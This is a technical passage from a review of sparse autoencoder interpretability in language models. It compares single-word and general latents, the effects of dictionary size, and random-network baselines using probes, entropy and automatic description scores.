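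Other latents often made up for the missing one. With LlamaScope, a collection of autoencoders for Llama models, ablation no more than doubled the word's rank for 96 to 98% of latents. With GemmaScope, the figure was 62 to 71% in the two Gemma-2 models and 91% in Gemma-3-1B. Cho and colleagues attribute such differences to how researchers trained the autoencoders. But they used LlamaScope only on Llama-3.1-8B and the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, so differences between the language models could be responsible instead. Their comparison of 627 matched words in two Gemma models is more convincing, because two kinds of autoencoder gave different effects in the same model.

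### What a larger dictionary changes

If the invented distribution above continued to 100,000 latents, still only ten would be active on at least 1% of tokens. The number active on at most 0.01% would rise from 9,001 to 99,001, or from 90% of the dictionary to 99%. The language model would be the same, and the average token would have only about 24% more active latents. A statement such as "most features are specific" therefore means little unless the size of the dictionary is also given.

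Cho and colleagues compared real dictionaries for GPT-2 Small. As the number of latents per layer rose eightfold, from 3,072 to 24,576, the share they counted as single-word latents rose from 0.8% to 1.48%, so the number of such latents grew about fifteenfold. For ablation, they used another definition that selects latents only from the top 1% of each layer on one measure. By that definition, the share was 0.96% in a dictionary with 16,000 latents and 1.00% in one with 65,000. Because the definition caps the share at 1%, these results cannot show how the share depends on dictionary size.

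Larger dictionaries often split a general latent into narrower ones. Among Sun and colleagues' alphabet latents, one affects tokens that begin with C and is active on 14% of tokens, while another affects tokens that begin with "cu" and is active on 0.6%. Splitting can reduce the number of latents counted as general. If a latent active on 3% of tokens splits into three that are each active on 1%, a researcher who classes latents above 2% as general will count one fewer general latent and three more specific ones.

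Splitting makes specific features look too numerous, but autoencoders can also miss features, which makes them look too few. Korznikov and colleagues showed with artificial data that autoencoders can miss most of the rare features. Nobody has measured which error is larger for grammatical features. Some latents are also never active, so they add to the size of the dictionary without representing anything. Ayonrinde cites an autoencoder with 34 million latents, of which 64.7% were inactive.

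With a Matryoshka autoencoder, researchers don't have to choose a single dictionary size. It contains several dictionaries nested inside one another, each trained to reconstruct the activations as well as possible. Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, used one trained on Gemma-2-2B, with 32,000 latents in five nested sets. The early latents capture widely applicable information, and the later ones add finer detail. The latents fall in this order because the training objective pushes the smallest dictionary to cover as much as possible. The order shows which latents are most useful for a rough reconstruction, but not that the model itself arranges its features in levels.

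Latent 49 in this dictionary responds to possessive pronouns such as "his" and "their", and Lepori and colleagues label latent 389 "Questions". Latent 389 could be the missing general feature for questions, but the evidence so far is weak. The label is based on the passages that activate the latent most, and both published examples, "Does anyone have a more precise idea?" and "Does one exist?", are yes/no questions that begin with "does". The latent may instead respond to an auxiliary at the start of a sentence. To find out, researchers would need to check whether it is also active on "I wonder what the lion ate" and inactive on "Never did the lion sleep".

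## What untrained networks already contain

Probes trained on an untrained BERT scored above 60% on parts of speech. With a flexible enough alignment map, Pythia models with random weights appeared to run an algorithm they had never learned. Random networks are therefore a useful baseline, because if a method finds a feature equally well before and after training, the finding is not evidence that the model learned it.

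The untrained baseline is hard to beat because random weights destroy very little information. Before training, every token in the vocabulary has its own random vector. In a space of 768 dimensions, the cosine similarity between two such vectors is typically only about 0.04 in size. Suppose all the vocabulary vectors have length 1, and the layers add a random vector of the same length to the vector for "dogs". The dot product of the result with the vector for "dogs" is still about 1, while its dot products with 50,000 other vocabulary vectors are typically about 0.05 in size, and the largest is about 0.2. A linear probe can therefore identify the word almost without error.

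A probe on an untrained network can decode any feature determined by a word's identity by memorising the labels of words in its training data. But the network's random vectors for "dogs" and "cats" are unrelated, so the probe can't extend the label "plural" from one to the other. Its accuracy should therefore fall to chance on words left out of its training data, except when the tokeniser splits them. For example, two rare plurals that both end in a separate token "s" share a vector at that position even in a random network.

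### Random recurrent encoders

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) compared what recurrent networks learn about grammar from different tasks, with untrained networks as a baseline. They trained a multilayer probe on the usual 45 part-of-speech tags and on 1,327 "supertags", which also specify what a word combines with (for example, that a verb needs a noun phrase on each side).

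The table gives accuracies in percent at the first layer above the word vectors, for probes trained on all the labelled sentences, on 10% of them and on 1%. The trained network is a bidirectional language model trained on 63 million sentences. The "usual tag" baseline gives every word its most frequent tag in the probe's training data.

| Labels | Data used | Untrained network | Trained network | Usual tag |
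|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | All | 93.7 | 96.7 | 89.9 |
| Part of speech | 10% | 90.5 | 96.0 | 88.6 |
| Part of speech | 1% | 74.5 | 94.8 | 81.8 |
| Supertag | All | 85.4 | 93.0 | 71.6 |
| Supertag | 10% | 77.0 | 90.1 | 68.3 |
| Supertag | 1% | 60.9 | 83.9 | 62.3 |

When the probe trains on all the data, the untrained network scores only 3 points below the trained one on parts of speech. It also beats guessing each word's usual tag by almost 14 points on supertags, so the probe must be using the surrounding words as well as the word itself. With 1% of the data, the untrained network does worse than that guess on both sets of labels, while the trained one loses only 2 points on parts of speech and 9 on supertags.

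Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was recovering neighbouring words from the random activations and memorising which combinations go with which tag. Memorising requires many examples, which would explain the collapse when there were fewer. To test this, they trained probes to predict a nearby word from a single activation. These probes were more accurate on the untrained networks than on any trained one. Trained networks therefore preserve neighbouring words less well, even though they do better on grammar, which is good evidence that training reorganises the information instead of just passing it on.

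When the probe has enough labels, access to context can matter more than training. On supertags, the untrained network, which reads in both directions, slightly beat a trained language model that reads only left to right (85.4% against 84.9% at its best layer). With 1% of the labels, the trained model was far ahead. Training can also make grammar harder to decode. Networks trained to copy their input scored below the untrained ones on parts of speech when the probe had all the labels.

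Parts of speech were easier to decode from the untrained networks' first layer (93.7%) than from their second (90.5%), while distant neighbours were easier to identify from the second. Peters and colleagues had found a similar order in ELMo, with more local syntax in its lower layers than in its higher ones. Part of that order may come from the architecture of recurrent networks rather than from training.

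### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for sparse autoencoders, in work that appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared each trained model with four altered versions:

| Version | Weights | Word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | trained |
| Re-randomised, including word vectors | random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | random, chosen the same way |
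| Re-randomised, excluding word vectors | random, as above | trained |
| Step 0 | the model's actual starting weights | the actual starting vectors |
| Control | trained | a new random vector every time a token occurs |

The three random versions preserve a stable link between a word and its vector, and the control removes it. "Dogs" enters the control network as a different vector each time it appears, so the activations carry no usable information about the text.

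The researchers trained top-k autoencoders on the residual stream, with 64 latents per unit and 32 latents active per token. They sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder and had Llama-3.1-70B describe them. They then gave the model passages with some tokens marked, and it used the description to judge whether those tokens activate the latent. The score is the probability that a correctly marked passage receives a higher rating than an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

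Descriptions of latents were about as accurate for the random versions of Pythia-6.9B as for the trained version. Their scores overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. In Pythia-70M, the random versions scored lower than the trained one, and this gap narrowed as the models grew. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose description scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

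On most other common measures, including how much of the variance the autoencoder explained, the random versions were also closer to the trained model than to the control. Step 0 differed from the trained model more than the re-randomised versions did. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because training changes the size of the weights, and re-randomising preserves the trained size. A random baseline can therefore look weaker than it should if its weights have the wrong scale.

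The gap narrows in larger models, and Heap and colleagues speculate that this is because larger autoencoders have more specific latents, which are easier to describe. This is plausible, since an autoencoder for Pythia-70M has 32,768 latents, fewer than the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, while one for Pythia-6.9B has 262,144, or about five per token. But the researchers also trained much smaller autoencoders on Pythia-1B, with two latents per unit and only four active at a time. These had similar description scores even though they explained much less of the variance, so the number of latents is probably not the whole explanation. Larger models also have wider activations, in which random word vectors interfere less with one another.

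The small autoencoders point to another problem with description scores. These autoencoders reconstructed the activations poorly, but their scores hardly reflected this. Korznikov and colleagues found the same problem when they tested partly random autoencoders.

### Token-distribution entropy

Heap and colleagues expected the latents of random networks to be simpler than those of trained ones, even when the scores were equal. To check this, they took the passages that activate each latent most strongly and calculated the entropy introduced earlier, H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ in bits, where pₜ is token t's share of the activation. A latent active only on "record" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one whose activation is spread evenly over eight tokens has −8 × (1/8) × log₂(1/8) = 3 bits. If half of the activation is on one token and the rest is spread evenly over four others, the entropy is 0.5 × 1 +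 4 × 0.125 × 3 = 2 bits. Their published values for individual latents all lie between 0 and 1, even for latents active on many tokens, so they probably rescaled the measure, which doesn't affect comparisons between versions of a model.

In trained models, average entropy rose with depth, so later latents were less tied to single tokens. In random models, entropy tended to be lower than in both the trained model and the control, and latents did not become more complex with depth. The control had high entropy throughout. Randomly sampled latents from Pythia-6.9B illustrate the pattern. Each cell averages just two latents, so only the broad trend is meaningful. The random model here keeps the trained word vectors.

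| Layer | Trained | Random | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| 12 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.58 |
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.57 |

At layer 24, the two trained latents have an average entropy of 0.59, about the same as the control. High entropy therefore doesn't mean that a latent is abstract. A latent that responds to random tokens and one that responds to every plural noun both spread their activation widely. Telling them apart requires a second measure, such as the description score. The two trained latents scored 0.70 and 0.80 on it, while the two from the control scored below 0.5.

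In the random versions, latents with higher entropy generally had worse descriptions. This relationship was weaker in the trained model, because some latents responded to many tokens and still had accurate descriptions. One such latent, at layer 16, is active on numbers. Its published examples include addresses in Austria, Switzerland, Italy and Germany, so it may respond to house numbers specifically. The automatic description, "numbers often used as identifiers", is broader but still scored 0.96.

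Low entropy also doesn't show that a latent ignores context, only that it is tied to one token. A latent that responds to "that" only when the word introduces a relative clause has an entropy of zero, and so does one that responds to every "that". The first depends on sentence structure, which a random network has no way to recognise.

### How single-word latents raise the average score

Single-word latents are the easiest to describe, since "active on the word *record*" is a complete account that a language model can apply without error. A network with many of them will have a high average score even if the rest of its latents make no sense. Suppose that single-word latents score 0.95 in any network:

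| Network | Share of single-word latents | Score of the other latents | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Trained | 30% | 0.85 | 0.88 |

The averages are equal, but most latents in the trained network respond to something more general than a word, and their descriptions are fairly accurate. In the random network, the other latents score close to chance. These numbers are invented, but the published samples suggest a similar pattern. In the trained Pythia-6.9B, the two latents at layer 0 averaged 0.97, while the two at layer 28 averaged only 0.67. A high score therefore partly reflects how simple a latent is.

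Automatic descriptions can also make a single-word latent look like a concept. One latent at layer 12 of a random network responds to the token "hand". Its description refers to "physical body parts or objects held in the hand", although three of the five published examples contain the phrase "on the other hand". The description still scored 0.92, because anyone who reads it will choose the passages in which "hand" is marked. The test would need passages about fingers or wrists that don't contain the word "hand" to show whether the latent responds to the word or its meaning.

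### Why random layers keep sparse structure

An autoencoder works well only if each activation is a sum of a few directions from a long list, and it isn't obvious why a random network should produce such activations. Heap and colleagues consider whether language already has this structure and random layers preserve it, or whether random layers create it.

The first explanation is easy to derive for a single layer without a nonlinear function. Let z be a list of feature values, most of them zero, and let the columns of D be the features' directions. The input is x = Dz. After multiplication by a weight matrix W, it becomes

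x′ = Wx = (WD)z

Multiplying by W changes the feature directions from the columns of D to those of WD but leaves the feature values z unchanged. In the earlier example of superposition, the three directions were (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2). If W adds the second coordinate to the first, they become about (1, 0), (0.37, 0.87) and (−1.37, −0.87). When only one feature is active, the activation still lies on one of three distinct rays, so an autoencoder can learn to separate the features.

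An MLP also contains a nonlinear function, so Heap and colleagues tested its effect by simulation. They put three sparse features into two dimensions and passed the result through a random MLP. The outputs again formed distinct arms, with fewer points between them than before. This suggests that random layers may strengthen sparse structure as well as preserve it.

A larger simulation used 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. With a suitable sparsity penalty and enough latents, autoencoders recovered the features from the inputs almost perfectly. The researchers also compared these inputs with random noise that had the same mean and spread. Before the random MLP, the sparse inputs were much easier than the noise to reconstruct from a few latents. After it, the difference was small because the noise had also become easier to reconstruct. A random layer can therefore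 produce activations that an autoencoder can reconstruct from a few latents, even when the input contains no features.

Heap and colleagues repeated the comparison on GloVe, a set of static word vectors. The GloVe vectors were only somewhat easier to reconstruct than noise, and both became easier to reconstruct after passing through a random MLP. The simulations support both explanations, and they do not decide between them. Their control experiment is some evidence that the structure of the input matters more in a full transformer. The control model's word vectors were noise, and the autoencoders reconstructed its activations poorly, with errors that tended to grow from layer to layer. The comparison isn't exact, because the control model had trained weights, but it's hard to see why layers that make noise sparse in a simulation would not do so in that model.

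The simulations also leave out attention and the residual stream. The residual stream keeps the initial word vector as part of its sum at every layer, which alone could explain why single-word latents appear throughout a random transformer.

### What training adds

Bricken and colleagues had already tested whether their latents reflected the model or just the text. They shuffled the entries of every weight matrix in a one-layer transformer, which keeps the weights' values but destroys their arrangement, and trained an autoencoder on the result. Many latents responded to single tokens, such as "span", "file", "nature" or a full stop. Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers could not make sense of them. They concluded that training creates richer structure than the token distribution alone provides. They based this on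 reading examples, but their conclusion agrees with the entropy results from much larger models.

They also offered an argument that doesn't depend on which texts activate a latent. An autoencoder is trained only on activations, not on what the rest of the network does with them. If a latent for Arabic script also makes Arabic characters more likely as the next token, that match can't come from the autoencoder's training data. In the trained model, a language model given a latent's description could identify which tokens the latent promotes 74% of the time, compared with 58% for descriptions of single units and 50% for guessing. In a random network, a latent's effects on the output should bear no relation to its description. Effects on the output are therefore a better test of learning than activation patterns, although Bricken and colleagues do not report the same score for their shuffled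 model.

Heap and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones. They suggest that language differs from chess because many of its meaningful concepts are rare and coincide with particular words, so a random network preserves them along with the words. A chess concept such as a fork, in which one piece attacks two others, depends on how several pieces are arranged, so no single token identifies it. By the same reasoning, a random baseline should be strong for parts of speech, which words largely determine, and weak for a pending gap or the subject of a distant verb.

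The most recent random baseline doesn't use autoencoders. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, looked for categories such as animals, emotions and conjunctions in the signs of individual units. They gave a model one token at a time and recorded whether each unit was positive or negative. If p is the share of a category's words for which a unit is positive, and q is the same share for the other words in the vocabulary, the unit's score is

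score = (1 + |p − q|) / 2

A unit that is positive for 80% of animal words and 30% of other words scores 0.75, which was the threshold for counting a category as discoverable. The researchers tested 175 categories in trained models and in models with the same architecture and random weights:

| Model | Average score, trained | Average score, random | Categories discoverable, random |
|---|---|---|---|
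| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.84 | 0.68 | 11 of 175 |

All the categories were discoverable in the trained Qwen and Gemma models, as were 168 of the 171 that could be tested in trained Mistral. A search without predefined categories also found almost nothing in the random models. Its only result was a group in Mistral that contained unrelated words such as "widely", "itched" and "installed".

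Chance is a simpler explanation for the scores above 0.5 in random models than the one Nalagatla and colleagues give. They attribute the scores to similarities between the input vectors, which they think are stronger in Mistral because its vocabulary is smaller, but random word vectors have no reason to be more alike within a category. If a unit's sign is a coin toss for each word, the share of positive signs among n words has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. With 50 words this is 0.07, and the largest deviation among 4,096 units would be about 3.7 times as much, for a score of 0.63. With 12 words, the top score would be about 0.77, which passes the threshold. A smaller vocabulary contains fewer of a category's words as single tokens, so some of Mistral's 11 categories may have passed by chance.

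This result doesn't contradict the one from Heap and colleagues. A random network can easily have a latent for "dog" and another for "cat", but nothing makes its activations for the two words similar. Training groups related words together, and the test with 175 categories measures that grouping, so the random models were almost certain to fail. Their failure confirms that word categories in individual units come from training, but it doesn't show how many of a trained model's latents are more than word detectors.

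### Specific and general features before and after training

No published study appears to count specific and general features in both trained and random networks with the same method. The answer therefore has to be inferred from separate measurements, and it depends on which of the three senses of "specific" is meant.

| Sense of "specific" | Trained networks | Random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to few tokens | Common in early layers, less so in later ones (measured as an average) | Probably the majority at every depth (inferred from averages and examples) |
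| Active on little text | Individually rarer, but far more numerous (measured) | Probably the same (inferred from word frequencies) |
| Serves one grammatical rule | Both kinds exist, with the most sharing in agreement (measured for units) | No feature serves a rule (inferred) |

For the first sense, Heap and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, but average entropy doesn't determine how many latents are specific. An average of 0.5 bits could come from 100 latents with 0.5 bits each, or from 90 with 0 bits and ten with 5 bits. Specific latents probably outnumber general ones in random networks, given the low averages and the many single-word examples. The other latents that Bricken and colleagues saw in their shuffled model responded to more than one token, so a random network also has general latents in this sense, but without a clear meaning.

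In trained networks, the share of latents that count as responding to single words or tokens depends heavily on the definition. Under Cho and colleagues' strict criteria, only 0.12% of latents in GPT-2 Small were single-word latents. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that single tokens activated 76% of the latents in an autoencoder from the eighth layer of a GPT-2 model. This is a much weaker condition, since a latent for nouns could also respond to "dog" on its own. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) uses an intermediate definition, which counts a latent as dependent on tokens if more than half of its activation falls on 30 of them. Between 30% and 78% of the latents met this condition, depending on the model, layer and text, but they had been selected for ranking highest in a search for reasoning features. None of the three figures has a counterpart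 from a random network, so they can't show how much training changes the share of such latents.

Some evidence suggests that trained models move beyond token identity in their early layers. Cho and colleagues compared the directions of latents in neighbouring layers of GPT-2 Small and found that 86.8% of those in the first layer had no close match in the second, compared with only 16.0% between the second and third layers. Most of the single-word latents were in the first layer, so this change fits the rise in entropy that Heap and colleagues found. The evidence would be stronger if a random network showed no such change between its first two layers.

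In the second sense, how much text a feature is active on, word frequency alone predicts that a random network will have many rare features. Suppose an autoencoder has exactly one latent for each of the 50,000 tokens in a vocabulary, and the token of rank r makes up a fraction 0.088/r of the text, which is roughly how word frequencies behave. Then only eight latents are active on at least 1% of the text, and about 98% are active on at most 0.01%. Specific latents are individually rarer than general ones and vastly outnumber them, even though the network has learned nothing.

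Peter and Søgaard and Ayonrinde measured almost the same curve in trained models, with exponents close to 1, so the curve alone is weak evidence about training. A real autoencoder on a random network has many latents active on each token (32 for Heap and colleagues), so the example accounts for only some of them. Sun and colleagues found dense latents in Gemma but tested only the trained model, so it is unknown whether random networks have similar ones.

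The third sense, whether a feature serves one grammatical rule or several, hardly applies to a random network, because its predictions don't follow any rule that a feature could serve. But its units can still respond differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In BLiMP's determiner-noun sets, for example, the sentences in each pair differ in words such as "this" and "these" or "chair" and "chairs". Attention in a random network mixes traces of these words into the activation at the final full stop, where Kryvosheieva and colleagues looked for responsive units. Some units would therefore probably respond consistently, and sets that share words would share units. Running their search on a random network would show how much of the overlap between agreement rules comes from vocabulary and how much from learned grammar.
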